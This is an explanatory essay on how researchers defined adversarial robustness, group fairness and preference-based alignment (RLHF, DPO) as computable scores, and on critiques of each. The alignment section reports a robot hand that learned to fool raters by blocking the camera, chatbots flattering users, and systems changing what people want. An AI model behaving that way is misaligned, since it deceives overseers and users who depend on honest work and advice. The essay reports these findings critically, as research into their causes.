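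Proving robustness also takes a lot of computation. Exactly checking a general network belongs to a class of problems with no known fast solution. Mangal and colleagues report that checking a small network after ordinary adversarial training could take up to five minutes per image, and they recommend designing networks for certification from the start. They favour certified defences but concede that few practitioners use them.

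### The case that the game matched no threat

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), a group that included Goodfellow himself, attacked the main justification for this research. Many defence papers called small changes a major security concern for systems in use. More than fifty defence papers used the same rules: the attacker receives a random test image and may alter it only within a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who makes a security claim has to name at least one real system whose attackers face roughly these rules.

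Gilmer and colleagues looked for a system in which an attack had to be undetectable and could not find one. People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but they can crop the picture heavily because their viewers will put up with it. A spammer designs an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. The author of a virus can rewrite the code in any way that leaves it working. In each case the attacker has to preserve something, such as the fight or the advertisement, but the result may look completely different from the original. A less noticeable change might sometimes help the attacker.

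The examples in the defence papers were also weak. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver trying to avoid speeding tickets would gain little from invisibly altering a licence plate, because a human reviews misread plates, whereas a spray that overexposes the photograph makes the plate unreadable to the human too.

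Even if an attacker did need to be subtle, a cap on pixel changes would be a poor measure of subtlety. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but it changes many pixel values by large amounts. The norm ball excludes such changes, so a network can score well and still fail on them.

Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker may not need to alter an image at all. If a network makes mistakes on ordinary images, the attacker can submit ordinary images until one works. Adversarial training defends against small alterations, but it often makes this simpler and more plausible attack easier by raising the error rate on ordinary images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, that rate rose from 4.8% to 12.7%.

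To test the point, they attacked the handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which was then the best defence of its kind. They left each digit alone and changed the background pixels without limit. Anyone could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at random also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of how it worked. Mądry and colleagues had not claimed that their network would resist such changes, so these results do not refute their work. But the results show that their score is a poor guide to how well the network resists an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable.

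The argument applies only to papers that claimed to improve security, and the search for a realistic case relied on what Gilmer and colleagues call sketches. In the paper, Goodfellow also disagreed with part of the argument. His co-authors held that a model with more errors should be easier to attack, but he replied that an attacker cares more about whether errors are easy to find and repeat. Small-change attacks produce errors that are very easy to find, even if those errors make up a tiny part of the space of possible images.

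### What attackers did in practice

Four years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples in use. Some of the researchers worked at Meta and Norton, and the team obtained the records of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the system.

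Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 used cropping. Others left out the logo or misspelled words such as "password". Phishers can make these simple changes without computing gradients, and have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they could not be certain how a given page was made. They also looked only at pages the detector classified with low confidence. A successful gradient attack might make the detector misclassify a page with high confidence, which would have kept that page out of the sample.

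Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. A search of a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". At Facebook, the classifier that examines a post is the last of four layers of defence against spam. The earlier layers look for automated activity, fake accounts and unusual behaviour, and spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. This makes it hard to run an attack that depends on thousands of test queries. The head of AI at the security company Sophos accepted that adversarial examples exist, but asked "why prioritize this one?" when many other, more common attacks already got through.

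Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on machine-learning security at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a real system, although one might have expected reviewers at security conferences to insist on realistic threats.

### Replies from the field

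Goodfellow replied that the game was only a toy problem. He compared norm balls to the fruit fly in genetics, a convenient organism that researchers study to learn about others. He had hoped that a simple idea would solve the toy problem and also protect models from attacks that are harder to measure, but in the same lecture he called the outcome disappointing. The best defences came from training directly on the score, and they did not resist attacks outside the norm ball. His reply therefore justifies the choice of problem in 2014 better than the thousands of papers that followed.

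Mangal and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer, citing later experiments in which resistance to small changes brought some resistance to other kinds of change. They also note that the mathematics is reusable. For example, a researcher can limit the angle of a rotation in the same way as the change to a pixel. Both views can be right, because a method may carry over to a new problem even when a network trained with it does not.

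Another reply is that resistance to small changes is necessary for robustness, though not sufficient. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, accept that the standard limit is unrealistic, but argue that a model which fails even under this limit will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. This is a good reason to distrust a model with a low score, but it doesn't show that a high score makes a model trustworthy. The argument also assumes that the attacker can set every pixel exactly, which someone with a spray can or a printed sticker cannot do. And if making a system resist small changes causes more errors on ordinary images, the system can pass the test and still become less safe.

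The scientific case is stronger than either of these. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while an attacker who searches for failures might find it quickly. A determined search that finds nothing is therefore evidence of reliability that random testing could never provide. Mangal and colleagues add that adversarial examples reveal what a model has learned. A classifier that changes its answer because of meaningless specks is relying on something other than the animal in the picture. One well-known attack made a classifier label a cat as guacamole. Carlini said in his talk that nobody will really do this, but that the attack points to something fundamental about these models.

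### How much of the worry the formula kept

The formula preserved the most valuable part of the original worry, that average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. It also captured almost exactly the puzzle that Szegedy and colleagues had started from. It captured much less of what matters for security, because it ignores the attacker's goals, the resources an attack requires, how the rest of the system would respond to a wrong answer, and every input outside the norm ball.

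For risk-focused work, the most important loss is that this definition doesn't cover large changes made by a system optimising for a score. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues imagined has the same problem with its learned judge of cleanliness. The robot can rearrange the whole room, while robust accuracy is measured on labelled photographs whose pixels each change by at most 8/255. A judge with perfect robust accuracy could therefore still give a high score to a room that isn't clean.

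## Fairness defined as equal statistics across groups

Fairness researchers also turned a broad worry into something they could compute, but they ended up with several conflicting formulas. They worried that a model would treat people worse because of their race, sex or another legally protected trait. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains why the simplest remedy, hiding the trait from the model, doesn't work. The remaining data often reveal the trait, as a home address can reveal race. Researchers therefore kept the trait and used it to check the results. They defined fairness through group fairness metrics, which are statistics, such as error rates, that should be equal across groups.

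### Three kinds of equality

The COMPAS data show how much the choice of metric matters. Through a public records request, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people assessed before trial and checked who had a new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score above 4 as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

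| Defendants | Low risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

In the definitions below, $A$ is a person's group, $\hat Y = 1$ means the model labels the person higher-risk, and $Y = 1$ means the person is arrested again within two years.

**Demographic parity** requires the model to give the label equally often in both groups:

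$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b)$$

COMPAS fails this test, since 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants received a higher-risk label.

**Equalized odds** requires equal error rates. Among people with the same outcome, the label must be equally common in both groups:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = b), \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

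COMPAS fails this test too. Its false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom it had labeled higher risk, was 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. Its false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom it had labeled low risk, was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

**Calibration** requires a given score $S$ to mean the same thing in both groups:

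$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = b) \quad \text{for every } s$$

A closely related condition, predictive parity, requires that the same share of people above the cutoff in each group be arrested again. This share, called the positive predictive value, was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so COMPAS came close to meeting this condition.

Demographic parity is useful in hiring and university admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions. But Hardt and colleagues point out that a bank could satisfy it by lending to qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. This could happen by accident if the bank had little data on one of the groups. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups' outcome rates differ. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 50% of one and 30% of the other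 will be arrested again. A model that flagged exactly those people would violate demographic parity, and any model that satisfied it would have to mislabel at least 10% of everyone.

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues also showed how to achieve equalized odds without retraining a model, by using a different cutoff for each group and sometimes randomising decisions. The adjusted tool can then do no better for any group than the original score allows for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the harm from poor predictions about a minority now falls on the organisation making the decisions, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

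### Why both sides of the COMPAS dispute had correct numbers

ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias because its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its predictive values did not. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two claims with one equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

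FPR and FNR are a group's false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is its positive predictive value. The base rate, $p$, is the share of the group with a new arrest, so $p/(1-p)$ is the ratio of people with a new arrest to people without one.

The equation follows from counting correct and wrong flags. The model correctly flags a share $(1-\text{FNR})$ of the people who will have a new arrest. Because PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong flags for every correct one. The product of these two factors is the number of wrong flags per person who will have a new arrest. Multiplying it by $p/(1-p)$ gives the false positive rate, which is the number of wrong flags per person who will not have a new arrest.

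Suppose that a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will have a new arrest and the tool flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of its flags, so it also wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people who will have no new arrest, or 30%. In the second group the base rate is 30%. The tool correctly flags 210 of 300 people and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700, or 12.9%. People who will have no new arrest are therefore more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the tool's PPV and FNR are the same for both.

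If base rates differ between groups, no tool can have equal predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates across them, except in extreme cases such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27.5%. That is still far below the 44.8% for Black defendants, so most of the gap that ProPublica reported would have remained.

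A designer can still choose which statistic to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept the same predictive value for both races and lowered the Black false positive rate to the white level, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who are later arrested again. She suggests that letting predictive values differ may be better, at least in some cases, for example by setting a separate cutoff for each race.

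The choice affects how long people spend in jail. If a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, Black defendants with no later arrest would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants in the same group. Differences in criminal history explain only part of this gap. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that among defendants with no later arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

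All of these figures use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates are distorted, and so is every metric here except demographic parity, which doesn't use the outcome. ProPublica's data also contained a processing error that, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1% but hardly affected the error rates.

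### What Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan added

Chouldechova's equation applies to a single cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about the scores themselves. They required strict calibration, meaning that 60% of the people in each group with a score of 0.6, for instance, must have the predicted outcome. They also required the average score of people who will have that outcome to be the same in both groups, and likewise for people who will not. They showed that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

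A short calculation shows why. Let $m_1$ be the average score of people who will have the outcome and $m_0$ the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated group, the overall average score equals the base rate, so

$$p = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad m_0 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-m_1).$$

If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, the last equation holds for both groups only when $m_1 = 1$ and $m_0 = 0$. The tool would have to give a score of 1 to everyone who will have the outcome and 0 to everyone else.

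Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result covers any method of estimating risk, including a judge's own assessment, so replacing COMPAS with people would not remove the conflict.

There are good reasons to want each condition. If a score of 7 means a higher risk for one race than for the other, a judge has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by race. People who will commit no crime have also done nothing to deserve a higher average score than similar people in another group. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up. Mathematics can be used to work out the harm from each choice, but someone still has to decide who should bear it.

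### From metrics to benchmarks

Many researchers responded by picking one metric and trying to improve it. In a simplified version of a common approach, they train a model to minimise

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\bigl|\text{FPR}_a(\theta) - \text{FPR}_b(\theta)\bigr|,$$

where $L$ measures ordinary prediction error, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gap between the groups matters. With $\lambda$ at zero this is normal training. Raising it usually narrows the gap and lowers accuracy, so a researcher who tries many values can draw a curve of one against the other. A new method counts as progress if it gives higher accuracy for the same gap.

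Defining fairness this way made it easy to produce papers. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers. Some methods change the training data, others change the training itself, and others adjust the finished model's predictions, as Hardt and colleagues did with their separate cutoffs. Software packages such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 supplied datasets, metrics and methods together, much as CleverHans had supplied attacks to people working on adversarial examples.

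Researchers also relied heavily on a few public tabular datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, examined 558 fairness articles published between 2014 and June 2021. They found 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared only once. Adult was the most popular, with 118 uses, followed by COMPAS with 81 and German Credit with 35.

Adult contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit describes 1,000 people who applied for credit at a German bank, and the model has to rate each as a good or bad credit risk.

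Fabris and colleagues question whether the three tables are suitable as general tests, citing their age, noisy data, serious coding mistakes and contrived tasks. One task, for example, is to guess a person's income in 1994, and few if any real decisions seem to depend on that guess. Researchers can't reliably recover a person's sex from the published codes in German Credit, yet Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used it to test for sex discrimination.

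### The objection that fairness is not a property of a model

Selbst, boyd and colleagues, who had worked in the field, made the best-known objection to this programme in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Computer scientists often describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it, a practice called abstraction. Selbst and colleagues argue that courts and employers can be fair or unfair, but that it is a mistake to look for fairness in a model on its own, because the harm occurs in the social setting that abstraction leaves out.

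Selbst and colleagues' main example is a judge who receives a risk score as advice. Suppose that a tool has a false positive rate of 20% for both Black and white defendants. The judge releases half of the white defendants with a high-risk label but only a quarter of the Black ones. Among people who would have committed no crime, the court then detains 10% of the white defendants and 15% of the Black defendants, even though the tool's false positive rates are equal. Selbst and colleagues cite evidence that judges follow such scores inconsistently.

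A method that works for one decision may also be wrong for another. When an employer screens CVs, a false positive leads to an unnecessary interview, while a false negative ends a qualified applicant's chances. In a bail hearing, a false positive can keep someone in jail. Selbst and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric has to depend on the setting, and cite the impossibility results as proof that it cannot be made by mathematics alone.

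They also argue that statistics about outcomes miss part of what fairness means. An American employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but may be free to fire the same person for another reason, even though the outcome is the same. Hardt and colleagues had already proved a version of this limit. Two situations with different causes, one that seems fair and one that seems unfair, can produce identical statistics for prediction, outcome and group, so no test based on those statistics can tell them apart.

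Introducing a tool may also change the institution that uses it. Judges punish people for many reasons, including deterrence and rehabilitation, but a risk score measures only how dangerous someone seems. Judges who see such scores every day may come to care more about danger and less about their other aims. Selbst and colleagues say that it is sometimes best not to build a tool at all.

Better measurement could answer part of this objection. Anyone with the court's records can calculate error rates for the judge's decisions instead of the tool's labels, and Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to both. But no metric can settle whether the court should use a risk score at all. Selbst and colleagues argue mostly from examples, so their paper doesn't show how often a model that passes a fairness test leads to unfair decisions.

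Researchers are still developing the argument. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) point out that institutions need abstraction too, because a caseworker in an employment office can't work with every detail that a data scientist knows. They examined the tender for a system that would recommend jobs to unemployed people and traced how omissions in the specification could cause problems elsewhere in the service. They are concerned more with who decides which details to leave out than with abstraction in general.

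### What researchers found when they reviewed their own field

Two reviews of conference papers support the complaint that researchers had defined fairness narrowly. In *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024) started with 681 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept the 139 that used both a formal definition of fairness and a model that makes decisions. Most of these papers analysed existing data, and 73% of the datasets with a recorded origin came from the United States.

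Researchers usually reduced gender to male and female and race to Black and white, and they generally excluded people outside these categories. About 90% of the papers did not define the labels they used. Only 16% acknowledged any limitation of their data, and 1.4% did something about one. Because Chien and colleagues selected papers with formal metrics, these figures describe the mathematical part of the field, not everything the two conferences published.

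Laufer and colleagues included papers without formal metrics and found that 69% of FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 dealt with fairness. Most of these studied differences in outcomes between groups, and few examined whether the procedure was fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or standards for companies to apply to themselves, with little discussion of regulation.

Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people connected with the conference. Respondents generally believed its research had less practical effect than they had expected, and one worried that companies were adopting technical fixes as an empty gesture. Only 60 of the 918 people invited took part, so these answers may not represent the community.

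### The case for measuring anyway

The narrowness of group metrics is also useful, because it lets outsiders calculate them. Hardt and colleagues stress that their test needs only the prediction, the outcome and the person's group, not the formula or the training data, which companies often keep secret. ProPublica's reporters could therefore measure a commercial product's error rates from public records. Northpointe had to respond to specific error rates, and within a year the dispute had led researchers to a theorem about what any such product can achieve.

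People can also use a statistic to start a legal challenge. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a hiring test raises suspicion if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Selbst and colleagues criticise researchers for treating this ratio as the whole legal standard, when it is only the first step. The employer can then argue that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the person suing can try to show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

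But the metrics have two uses in this procedure. The ratio helps open the case, and a curve of accuracy against fairness could help show that a better alternative exists. The 80% guideline was written for employment, but applying it to COMPAS shows how the first step works. COMPAS labeled 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants low-risk, a ratio of 63%.

The argument is weaker where outsiders can't get the data. Lenders and Oloo describe a legal study of lending in the United States, where a law from the 1970s lets consumers see their credit reports but not the other information that lenders increasingly use, such as social media profiles and browsing history. Without that information, borrowers struggle to find out why a lender rejected them, let alone prove discrimination. In such cases, a right to information may help more than a better metric.

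### How fairness diverged from robustness

Robust accuracy could serve as the main score for adversarial examples because its definition contained no contradiction. Critics had to look outside the formula, at spammers and phishers, to show what it left out. In fairness research, the definitions conflicted mathematically, and within months of ProPublica's report researchers had proved that no single score could capture everything people meant by fairness.

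Researchers kept working on benchmarks after the impossibility theorems, publishing hundreds of papers on bias reduction, but part of the field turned to audits, documentation and law. Laufer and colleagues found that papers on law, ethics and social science increased over FAccT's first four years and became one of its most common themes. Fabris and colleagues responded to the weaknesses of the popular datasets by documenting more than 200 others. The theorems were probably only one reason for this turn, since public scandals and new laws also pushed researchers towards it.

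Group metrics remain important in 2025 and 2026, but they fit only some uses of language models. If an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, anyone with the records can compare selection rates across groups, and can also compare error rates if there is a reliable measure of who was qualified. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot often involves no yes-or-no decision, no later outcome to check, and no record of the user's race or sex, so equalized odds and calibration are undefined.

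Researchers who study language models therefore often test for stereotypes instead. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models associated speakers of African American English with racist stereotypes even when nobody mentioned race. Training on human feedback taught the models to conceal open racism but did not remove these associations, so asking the models directly about race could miss them.

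## Alignment defined as fitting human choices between answers

Christiano and colleagues found a way to work on the problem of goals that nobody can write down. They assumed that people reveal their objectives when they choose between two examples of behaviour, so they could learn what people want by predicting their choices.

### Turning choices into rewards

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word on web pages. They called that objective misaligned, because continuing a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, and then to rank the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. They trained a reward model on these rankings.

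A reward model gives each answer a number. To connect the numbers with people's choices, researchers usually use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r$ is the reward, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. This probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the answer with the higher reward, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

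The reward model's loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs, just as it would for a model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs.

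The formula simplifies how people choose. Christiano and colleagues had to allow for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. Raheja and Pochhi point out the deeper problem that people's choices can go in a circle. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce those preferences.

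### Raising the reward without drifting too far

Engineers next train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL term measures how far $\pi$ is from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers from $\pi$. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

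The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on answers typical of the starting model, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense.

Ouyang and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO for this step. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This requires several large models at once and a lot of tuning.

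### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result, that the best possible solution to the penalised problem has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

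$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore replace the rewards in the loss with the language model's own probabilities:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

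Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, for one pair, training has made the chosen answer about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start (a log-ratio of +2) and the rejected answer about one-twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3). The margin, the number inside the brackets, is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$. The implied chance that a person prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the implied chance was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

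With $\beta$ this small, the model has to change a lot to fit the data. The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown 148-fold, but the implied preference is still only 62%. Reaching 73% would take an increase of about 22,000-fold.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen answer has become less likely than it was at the start of training. Preference training can therefore make good answers rarer, which is one of the failures that Raheja and Pochhi classify.

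In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. One test was summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared summaries from the two methods directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

However, the two methods are equivalent only in theory. DPO usually learns from a fixed collection of answers, while PPO keeps generating new ones and can find good answers that the collection lacks. Raheja and Pochhi use this difference to explain why PPO has done better in some later comparisons where the preference data were not diverse.

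### What a small research group needed

Rafailov and colleagues worked with models of up to 6 billion parameters, while the largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion. They also didn't have to hire contractors to produce training data. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations that the AI company Anthropic had published, each ending in two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. GPT-4 did most of the evaluation. In one comparison with human judgments, it agreed with a person 67% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (65%). But its judgments depended on the prompt, and with a simple one it chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did.

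*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much other groups could then get ready-made. The researchers, from two American universities, wanted to know whether preference training reduces racial bias. They downloaded two open-weight models (models whose parameters are public), one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and trained them on Anthropic's public data and two other public collections. One of their methods needed a reward model, so they took one from the top ten of a public leaderboard. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) encourages statisticians to join in, and notes that some language models are small enough to run on a laptop.

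The DPO loss was also easy to vary. Raheja and Pochhi describe several well-known alternatives:

| Method | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|
| IPO | Aims for a margin of exactly 1, using a squared loss |
| KTO | Learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs |
| SimPO | Drops the starting model from the loss and adjusts for the length of the answer |
| ORPO | Combines imitation of good answers and preference training in one stage |

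IPO is an example of such a change. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a model can go on widening the gap between two answers long after it has learned which one people prefer. IPO's loss is the squared distance between the margin and 1. For the pair above, with a margin of 0.5, IPO's loss is 0.25. If the margin grew to 3, DPO's loss would fall to 0.05, but IPO's would rise to 4, so training would push the margin back toward 1.

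A group with a new idea for fitting human preferences could reuse the data, starting model and judge from an earlier paper, change one line of the loss and report a higher win rate. Raheja and Pochhi, who drew on more than 50 papers, complain that engineers had too many methods to tell which to use. They show that DPO, IPO and several others are versions of one general formula with different functions plugged in. Defences against adversarial examples had multiplied in much the same way.

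### Approval and benefit

A preference dataset records which answers people picked, and critics doubt that these choices are a good stand-in for people's values or for safety. Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could fix, such as careless or unrepresentative raters, and those they call fundamental because solving them would require a different method.

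The most serious fundamental problem is that the reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat picture, and the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. In another experiment they cite, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Training won't remove a fault that raters can't see, and it will encourage one that makes an answer look better.

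Choices between pairs also don't record how much better one answer is than the other. Suppose option A always looks worth 1 to a rater. Option B looks worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, when the rater overlooks its value. B looks worth 4 on average, but the rater picks A 60% of the time, so the reward model learns to score A higher.

Raters also disagree with one another. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Casper and colleagues object that the usual methods treat such disagreement as noise, so they favor the majority and may disadvantage a minority with different needs.

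*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues on more philosophical grounds that people build their preferences out of values and reasons, and that a single reward assumes people can weigh every value against every other. That assumption is reasonable for buying groceries or checking homework, but not for a moral dilemma. Preferences also change over time, and people may adapt them to bad circumstances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards that the people it affects have agreed on for its role, such as the standards of a good assistant.

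They accept that RLHF can work for narrow tasks, where raters answer a limited question such as how well a reply follows instructions. Their objection is therefore strongest against a general assistant that someone relies on for years. Somebody would still have to turn the agreed standards into training data, which may well involve asking people to compare answers again.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a record of what people clicked cannot establish what an AI system ought to do. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that RLHF and DPO both fit a snapshot of preferences that doesn't update as people and societies change. The most worrying objection for AI safety is in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which notes that a system can satisfy people's preferences either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want, and that a score based only on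 expressed preferences cannot show which happened.

### The evidence from flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, is the best-documented case of people approving of answers that don't benefit them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Each person saw only one version, so the experiment didn't test side-by-side choices, but it suggests that people choosing between answers would reward flattery.

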